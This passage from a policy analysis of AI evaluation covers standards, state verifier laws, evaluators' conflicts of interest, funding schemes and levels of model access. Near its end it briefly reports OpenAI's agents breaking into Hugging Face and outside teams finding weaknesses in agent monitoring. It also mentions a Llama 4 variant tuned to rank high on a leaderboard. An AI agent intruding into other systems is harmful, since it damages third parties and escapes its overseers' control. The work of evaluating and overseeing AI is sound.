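Industry replies that it knows the most about the subject. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told NIST that it wanted voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise and practical implementation" (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*). Developers do know things that outsiders cannot easily learn, such as which prompts bring out a model's abilities and what its training data contained.

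That is a strong reason to consult developers but a weaker reason to let them decide. A company that knows how to run the harder virology test also knows that the easier one will give a different result. McCaslin and colleagues consulted people from AI companies when they wrote STREAM but did not give the companies control of the text. The opposite danger is that people who have never run a large evaluation will write a standard that laboratories can't follow in practice.

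Excluding current employees would not remove the industry's influence either. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites research on how much evaluators and developers' staff share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. A committee of independent evaluators could therefore overlook the same harms as the companies. Specialists in hospitals, schools or disability rights would broaden the committee, but their employers are even less likely than computer scientists' employers to pay for their time.

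### Laws that point to missing standards

Lawmakers required standardised evaluations before committees had set the standards. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols. Yet Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that no such standards existed.

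The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly fills the gap. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act until a European standard is ready. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and not an accident of, say, how the questions were phrased, and external validity if it also holds outside the test. Paskov and colleagues had recommended all three before the Code was final, along with portability, which is how easily another institution can run the same test.

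A developer and a regulator could accept all of these terms and still disagree over whether five runs are enough. The Code helps by giving them a shared question, but they have to look elsewhere for the answer.

American states have mostly legislated about who may check AI systems. Their laws increasingly refer to independent verification organisations. An independent verification organisation is a licensed, expert body outside the developer that assesses whether an AI system meets stated criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* surveys the laws:

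| Law | Whom it affects | What it specifies in place of a test standard |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Organisations that want the state to designate them as verifiers; no developer has to hire one | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | AI auditors, who must register with the state by 2029 | Registration only |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Large frontier developers, which need an outside audit every year from 2028 | "Competent" auditors who are financially independent of the developers |
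| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | Companies that volunteer, and up to five verifiers in a pilot | Risk standards that the state sets |

California requires verifiers to document their methods, but a well-documented method can still be a poor one. The state agency that designates verifiers will have to judge whether their methods are good, and in doing so it may end up writing a standard.

Auditors in Illinois can verify that a developer carried out a risk assessment and followed its published policy, even without an agreed way of testing models. But if the developer concludes that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, auditors have no agreed standard for deciding whether the evidence is good enough, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions.

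Under Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, so a weak standard could hurt people who sue over a harmful product. A bill in Ohio would let each verifier choose which risks to assess. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards, and verifiers check the largest developers every six months.

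*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends introducing requirements in stages. A standards-setting body would start with criteria that evaluators can already check reliably, and add others as researchers learn how to measure them. Verifiers would have to admit when no reliable method exists, and could report that the evidence was insufficient. An oversight body, which need not be part of the government, would approve verifiers for particular kinds of work, so approval to assess AI tutors for classrooms would not automatically cover assessing a model's hacking ability. The paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain from laws that impose such requirements, but this advice would also stop verifiers from selling assurances they can't support.

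### Early standards, and a proposed task force

One reason to set standards early is that audits in Illinois start in 2028 whether or not SC 42 has finished, and until somebody writes a better rule, evaluators will tend to copy what developers already do. McCaslin and colleagues add that companies prepare their reports in a hurry, often with several teams contributing, and that a common list would help them avoid mistakes. They also point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. Reporting rules are more useful if they are in place before a scandal like that.

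However, a standard could make evaluators keep using a poor method. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. If a law had named that benchmark, developers would have gone on reporting scores on a faulty test until the law was amended. Paskov and colleagues favour standards, but acknowledge that standards could also burden evaluators with paperwork, discourage newcomers in a field short of skilled people, and lead the public to think the risks are under control.

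Early standards can avoid much of this conflict by covering reporting and evaluators' conduct while leaving the choice of benchmark open. A rule that developers must state the exact model version and the number of runs would have been as useful for SWE-bench in 2023 as for an agent test now. Reporting rules also go out of date, so any standard needs somebody to maintain it. For example, Evaluation Cards lists temperature as a basic setting, but some newer reasoning models do not let users set it.

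Paskov and colleagues proposed a permanent EU task force of independent researchers whom the EU has vetted. The task force would publish revised evaluation standards about once a year, or sooner if someone raised an alarm, and match them to an up-to-date list of risks. It would also say where a standard would not improve safety. Developers would promise to give it documents and access to their models.

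The task force could sit in the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum, both created by the AI Act. Panel members must be independent of industry, so developers could advise the task force but not belong to it. The Forum admits industry experts and gives CEN a permanent seat, which would make it easier to pass work to the formal committees. The Panel seems better suited to a group that will judge developers' evaluations, provided it can recruit enough people with recent experience. Paskov and colleagues also worry about recruitment, because public salaries may not match what AI companies pay, and strict conflict-of-interest rules could slow the work.

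Under their plan, the task force that writes the standards would also approve third-party evaluators and audit evaluations by those evaluators, developers and the EU's AI Office. This would let it learn quickly which rules fail in practice. But if an evaluator followed the rules and still missed a danger, the task force would be investigating its own standard. *Key Institutional Considerations* would divide the work, with one body setting requirements, research institutions testing whether the methods are valid, and another body approving and inspecting the verifiers. That arrangement needs more money and more specialists, but it would let people who did not write the standard look for faults in it.

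## How funding and employment affect an evaluator's independence

Reporting standards specify what evaluators should disclose about a test, but someone still has to decide what to test, how to test it and what the result means. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias those decisions, even if nobody lies or notices the bias.

### How a tie can bias a test

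Suppose a developer pays an evaluation group to test its customer-service agent. The payment could bias the group's choice of question, so that it checks whether the agent is polite instead of whether it leaks customers' details. If the group does test for leaks, it could use a weak method, such as asking outright for another customer's address, and leave out the patient trickery a real thief would try. If the agent leaks details in 3 of 200 conversations, the group could call leaks rare instead of pointing out that this rate would mean 15,000 leaks in a million conversations. It could also publish nothing.

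Readers who have the figures can correct an overly favorable interpretation. It takes a specialist to notice that a test method is too lenient, and outsiders cannot know about a report that was never published.

Ties can also bias a test against a developer. An evaluator may look harder for faults if it receives money from a rival company or from donors who believe that AI is extremely dangerous.

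### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, in a revised version of its paper.

A contractor then complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that Epoch had not disclosed OpenAI's involvement to many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that six contributors told a Stanford doctoral student they hadn't known OpenAI would have access that other developers lacked. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred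 Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 was launched. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder.

Epoch set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back to check OpenAI's results. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

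No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. That score is hard to compare with OpenAI's own figure, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

The 50 held-back problems are a weaker safeguard than they sound. Suppose a model scores about 25%, and Epoch compares its scores on the 50 and on the other 250. The standard error of the difference is

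√(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.25 × 0.75/250) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. Only a gap of about 13 points would stand out from chance, so a developer could gain several points from having seen the answers without the comparison revealing it.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor to the site types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings. If one model's rating is d points above another's, visitors should prefer it with probability

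1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena gave large developers an advantage. They examined about two million votes and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models in the months before launching Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 openly available models together received less than a third. Developers can use these data to learn what voters like.

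Private testing can inflate a rating through luck alone. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated version will score about 15 points too high on average. With 27 versions, the average inflation is about 20 points. A 15-point lead means visitors prefer a model only 52% of the time, but it can be enough to change the model's place in the ranking.

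The site's organisers, by then trading as LMArena, replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulation was flawed. They argued that versions of a model really differ, so a developer that picks the best one is choosing a better product. They added that they had published their policy on private testing a year earlier, that any developer could test models privately, and that they listed a score only for the model a developer released.

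Both sides accept that private testing took place, but they disagree about how much it matters. A lucky score in private testing doesn't affect a model's rating if the site counts only the votes cast after the developer has chosen a version. The developer still benefits from practice, because trying 27 versions teaches it more about the site's voters than trying two. Meta seems to have used that knowledge. It tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversation, and that version ranked second on the site, while the version it gave the public ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena publicly criticised Meta over this, although Meta was one of the large developers that LMArena supposedly favoured.

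The critics had a conflict of interest of their own, because several worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena's interests were changing too. It became a company in April 2025, raised $100 million the next month from investors that included the University of California's investment office, and later began selling evaluations to businesses, including developers. When the project relied on sponsorship, it would have lost some data if a developer left in anger, but now it could also lose a customer.

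### Donations, free credits and other business

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. Donations fund the group, and according to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also given METR access to their models and free tokens. As NPR found, METR acknowledged in one report that this support and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The unreleased models probably create the stronger incentive, because METR could buy its own tokens but can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer.

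METR does criticise the companies that help it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic's report did not give adequate evidence for this. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse, and in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

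Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evaluators in a related METR study had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

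The reviews are good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass a developer. They can't rule out a subtler bias, because METR agreed with Anthropic on the main question both times, and an evaluator that just wanted to stay on friendly terms might have done the same. To check for that bias, outsiders would need to see a case in which METR thought the risk was high.

Other evaluators sign contracts with the developers they test. Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that these contracts can create a conflict of interest. An evaluator may also do other work for the same client. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the developer. NPR pointed out that Accenture was already helping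 Anthropic promote its products to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

The danger of combining the two roles is familiar from accounting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

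### People who change sides

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool of specialists. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. The chief executive of Guidelight, another evaluation group, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

Evaluators who used to work at an AI company may still have a financial stake in it. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave an AI company usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed, so a former employee may be testing a company whose success would make them richer. The prospect of a future job at the company may be a bigger temptation, because the company can still decide whether to offer it.

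Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that evaluators need expertise and so have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. An evaluator with no such history would also be easier to mislead. This is a good reason to hire former employees, but it does not justify leaving their history out of the report or having them judge a product they helped to build.

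### Company money in universities

Many university researchers receive money from companies that sell AI models. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined the funding of AI professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. In March 2025, OpenAI announced $50 million in grants, computing and model access for 15 research institutions.

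These figures show how common the ties are, but they don't measure whether the ties change anyone's results. A grant is most likely to affect which questions researchers study. A professor who hopes to renew a company's grant may never consciously avoid an awkward topic, but will find it easier to write a proposal that the company likes. Doctoral students have another reason to be tactful, because the developers whose models they test are among the best-paying employers in their field.

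### What happened in other fields

Nobody has yet measured how much funding biases AI evaluations, but medicine has much better evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

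The sponsored studies scored about the same as the others on standard measures of quality and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias therefore probably entered before or after the steps that those measures check. A company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the difference could also come from something other than bias, since companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have reason to think a drug works.

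That explanation can't account for trials in which companies tested rival drugs against each other. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed such trials of newer schizophrenia drugs in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-funded trials, even though the three drugs in the title can't all be better than one another.

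An AI evaluator could fill in a reporting template and still have run a rival's model at a low setting when comparing it with the client's new model.

Evidence that changing the payments can reduce bias comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each factory used to choose and pay its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* how they worked with the state regulator to put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under different rules for two years:

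- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technical staff went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors whose measurements proved accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but when the researchers had the measurements repeated, 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

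This is stronger evidence than the Cochrane review because the researchers assigned the rules at random. But they introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a test of an AI agent. If a second laboratory repeated an agent test and got a different result, it would first have to rule out network faults and marking disagreements like those in the government institutes' joint tests.

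### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the AI industry's nearest equivalent to a conflict-of-interest code for outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published it in December 2025. The non-profit Transluce, one of the 12, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily and answer a checklist of questions about each evaluation. The Forum added stricter terms for embedded evaluators in its September 2026 open letter.

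| Subject | AEF-1 | The letter on embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer of the tested system must not have organisational or financial control of the evaluator (section 2.2) | Developers must not own or govern the evaluator |
| Payment | Covered by the rule against financial control | No payment or reward that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the developer |
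| Equity | Evaluators must disclose a stake that a competitor of the developer holds in them (2.4, question 3) | Covered by the rule against ownership |
| Employment | Evaluators must say whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor (2.4, question 5) | Covered by the general rule on conflicts |
| Disclosure | Evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts (2.4) | Evaluators must disclose conflicts and reduce them |

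Section 2.2 of AEF-1 contains a prohibition, whereas section 2.4 only requires evaluators to disclose conflicts. An evaluator can therefore have several such conflicts and still comply, as long as it reports them.

Accenture would have trouble meeting the letter's rule on other business if its work promoting Anthropic's products counts as significant. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which names Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, uses a different test. It says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A very large consulting firm can easily pass that test because no single client provides much of its income, but its partners may still want to keep the company as a client.

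### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In November, Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* whether the Forum's members are independent at all. He wrote that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities, and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Jaan Tallinn, for instance, led an early funding round for Anthropic and helps to fund AI safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bak-Coleman made an exception for a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

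He then applied METR's own policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning every detail of the conflicts. He thought most people would trust it less if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on grants from an oil investor's charity. He expected defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, which would reduce the personal gain. He answered that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to believe in an evaluator's independence.

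The comparison with oil is fair about appearances but less fair about incentives. A donor who holds Anthropic shares gains if evaluators reassure the public. But many of these donors give because they think AI could be catastrophic, and they may welcome alarming results. Together, these motives could produce evaluators who are harsh about distant catastrophes and lenient about a product's ordinary faults. Judging a donor's influence requires knowing what share of the evaluator's income the donor provides and whether the donor can stop paying after an unwelcome report.

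People involved in the Forum responded by sending Bak-Coleman AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained in December that AEF-1 ignores what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest, that almost all of its 39 references concern AI, and that about a third of them cite the Forum's own members. He described a hypothetical evaluator who has given his shares in a developer to his sister, is funded by the developer's investor, hopes to be invited to the next evaluation, and accepts a job offer from the developer during the current one. He wrote that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

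His real examples deserve a closer look:

One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks about working there. METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment, which was literally true. But METR disclosed the talks in its own report, in the section that Bak-Coleman cites as the source. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts therefore seems to have led to the disclosure of a conflict that its checklist missed, at least with an evaluator willing to volunteer the information.

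Disclosure helps readers less when they can't check the work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to rely on the judgement of the assessment team, which included someone who might soon have worked for Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team, which make it less likely that one person decided the outcome.

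A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR by September 2025 is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI. Another had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman found this work history on the two men's personal websites, so neither had hidden it. But AEF-1 covers only current employment, so the first man's old job does not appear in the METR report's checklist. This is the clearest gap in AEF-1 and the easiest to close. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

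In April 2025, OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi confirms that OpenAI signed an agreement in November 2026 for Goodfire to assess its models. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But he objects that AEF-1 would not forbid even outright control by a competitor. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

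These examples show that an evaluator can fill in the checklist accurately and still leave out facts that a reasonable reader would want. None of them shows that a conflict changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that any does. A few extra questions would cover past jobs, job talks, relatives' shares and donors' investments. A question about the hope of being invited back would be harder to write, because every evaluator that depends on a developer's permission would have to answer yes.

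### Other ways to pay for evaluations

Disclosing more would take evaluators little effort, but readers would still have to decide how much to discount each result. Changing who pays for evaluations and who chooses the evaluator could remove some conflicts of interest rather than only disclose them.

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading developers to pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period. They suggest a levy of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they expect to come to $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Five companies would then contribute $50 million to $250 million. METR alone raised $71 million in commitments in half a year, so the levy could support a few large evaluators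 but not dozens.

A levy pooled from many developers ends the evaluator's dependence on any one of them, but not on the industry. Evaluators might freely criticise one company but still hesitate to publish a finding that would slow down every contributor. If the levy is voluntary, companies can also reduce their contributions or stop paying. A legal duty to pay would solve that problem, but it would involve a political fight and require an agency to collect the money.

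Assignment by a neutral body, as in Gujarat, goes further because an evaluator can't win the next contract by being lenient. The Gujarat scheme would be difficult to copy exactly. Perhaps only a handful of organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so a random draw might send a team that lacks the necessary skill. It would be more sensible to draw from a short list for each subject. Evaluators would also lose time learning each new company's systems, and their staff could still hope for a job with the company they were sent to assess.

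Cooling-off periods address an evaluator's hope of a job with the developer. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if certain senior executives there worked on its audit while at the firm. A similar rule for AI might bar evaluators from joining a developer for a year after they assess it. This would most burden the people whose skills developers value most, and many might avoid evaluation work unless somebody paid them for the wait. Requiring evaluators to leave a project as soon as job talks begin would be less of a burden. American federal officials must step aside from matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Neither rule would address friendships, shared offices or a common view of which risks matter.

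Philanthropy costs developers and taxpayers almost nothing, and it has paid for much of the testing done so far. Koivula and Tlaie consider it unpredictable and too small for the job, although METR's fundraising since they wrote suggests that a famous evaluator can raise money successfully this way. Philanthropy mainly biases which questions get tested. Donors who worry about catastrophe pay for tests of catastrophic risk, while a school that wants to know whether an AI tutor misleads weaker pupils may find no funder. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns of "ideological" as well as industry capture, and proposes that lawmakers, not the evaluators, decide which risks call for regulation.

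Public money lets evaluators work without funding from developers or donors, and it can pay for tests that no customer wants. But elected politicians may hope to attract AI companies, and their priorities can change suddenly. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that included defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Specialists may also leave public bodies for better-paid jobs at the developers they used to test.

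The Gujarat results suggest combining several of these remedies. A compulsory levy could pay for assigned evaluators and for a second team to repeat some of the tasks. Repeating a fifth of them would add roughly a fifth to the cost of running the tests. The second team should come from a different kind of organisation, such as a university or a government institute, so that its members don't share the first team's donors and career prospects. Developers would have to accept whichever evaluators the neutral body sent, because a company that can turn evaluators away can still influence who tests it.

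## Who controls access to the models and publication of the findings

An evaluator with secure funding and no ties to a developer still needs the developer's permission to see anything the developer hasn't released. For a closed model, the developer decides which version an outsider may test, for how long, which internal records they may see, and often what they may publish. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with the developers. The three it wrote without any company's involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download.

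### What an evaluator can learn at each depth of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model, information about the model, and time to work. If an evaluator has only the public product and tests whether a new model could break into a company's network, the model will probably refuse to try. The refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and either could be hiding a real ability. Limits on the number of requests also make rare behaviour hard to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Tests on the public product also come too late to affect the decision to release it.

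An evaluator with black-box access before release can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. The developer may switch off the filters and supply a version trained not to refuse. If that version tries to break into a computer system and fails, that is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a refusal would be. The written reasoning can help show whether the model was really trying.

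Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This can make results more precise. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first and has a 30% chance of picking the right option. An evaluator who can see the probabilities reads the 30% directly, while one who estimates it by asking the question ten times has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 14 percentage points.

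White-box access is full access to the model, including the numbers it computes as it runs and the ability to train it further. An evaluator with this access could briefly train the model on network attacks. If it quickly became good at them, that would suggest it nearly had the ability already and ordinary prompts had failed to bring it out.

Information about the model helps evaluators interpret test results. An evaluator who knows what was in the training data can check whether it included the test questions, and one who has the developer's own results can look for dangers the developer missed. Evaluators also need time to fix faulty tests and run them again. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest access periods that Charnock and colleagues describe are more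 than 20 working days.

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It does not explain what any of these would involve. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Wording in the Code | When it might suit |
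|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

The matching is the researchers' own interpretation, and regulators may disagree. If regulators accept it, a developer could meet the Code's "best practice" with a level of access that the researchers say supports only basic assurance.

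These levels suit questions about a model, but some important questions are about the company. An evaluator with all of a model's weights still can't tell whether staff investigate alarms from their monitoring system, or whether someone abandoned a test after a worrying first result. The answers are in internal records and in what staff remember. METR tried to assess companies in this way in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public information could go into the public one.

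Staff are useful partly because outsiders don't know which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made this point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, saying that employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

### University researchers without an agreement

Most academics have less than AL1. They buy an account and accept the same terms of service as any other customer. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid customers to bypass its protective measures, but researchers have to try to bypass them to find out whether they work. A company's automated systems may not be able to distinguish such a researcher from a criminal.

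The artist Reid Southen lost his account with Midjourney, an image generator, after he showed that it could produce near-copies of stills from well-known films. He could open another account, but a research group that loses access halfway through a study may be unable to finish it or repeat its earlier results. A group that merely fears a ban may choose a safer subject without anyone outside the group knowing.

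*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed their rules for reporting faults (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). The name comes from the protection that some companies promise to people who report security faults. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

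Anyone planning to misuse a model could claim to be a researcher. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or another trusted body vouch for people in advance, or that companies give reasons for each account suspension and hear appeals. Vouching would be easier for a company to run, but it would favour people at well-known universities. Appeals would be open to everyone, though companies would need staff to read them.

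The proposal has had partial success. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption to American copyright law that would let AI researchers bypass digital locks, largely because it thought their difficulties came from the companies' terms and account rules, not the law. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs fault-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt for its own systems. Protection in the United States therefore still depends on whether each developer chooses to offer it.

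The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release, provided the evaluators follow conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. This comes close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but a developer first has to accept the evaluator's application, so an unknown doctoral student with an ordinary account may not benefit.

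A safe harbour would protect researchers who get past a filter, but it wouldn't give them deeper access, such as to unreleased models or the developer's records.

### Evaluators inside the companies in 2026

A few evaluators had that kind of access in 2026. Early in the year, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic, testing its systems for monitoring AI agents. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic gave substantial access to its internal systems and made staff available to answer questions. That summer, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour.

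METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI to test its monitoring of agents. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards. CNA reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. METR then began a longer assessment at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Of the four, Apollo has published the most complete terms.

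| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three weeks (21 July to 11 August) | About 11 weeks (mid-August to late October) | Four months, under November's agreement |
| Access | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's devices | Internal scores, computing figures, surveys and research records; Anthropic withheld a few items | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
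| Contact with staff | Some technical staff; OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site | About 15 interviews, and frequent meetings with two specialists | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others who approach it |
| Right to publish | A broad summary of a 61-page report | A public version of a report of about 100 pages | Two reports |
| Developer's right to redact | Sensitive information | Anything | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
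| Right to disclose redactions | None without OpenAI's agreement | METR can say that it redacted material and whether findings depend on it | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The last row of the table matters because readers can trust a report less if they know it has gaps. Otherwise they will take it as complete, and may be reassured to see no bad news when the developer has removed it.

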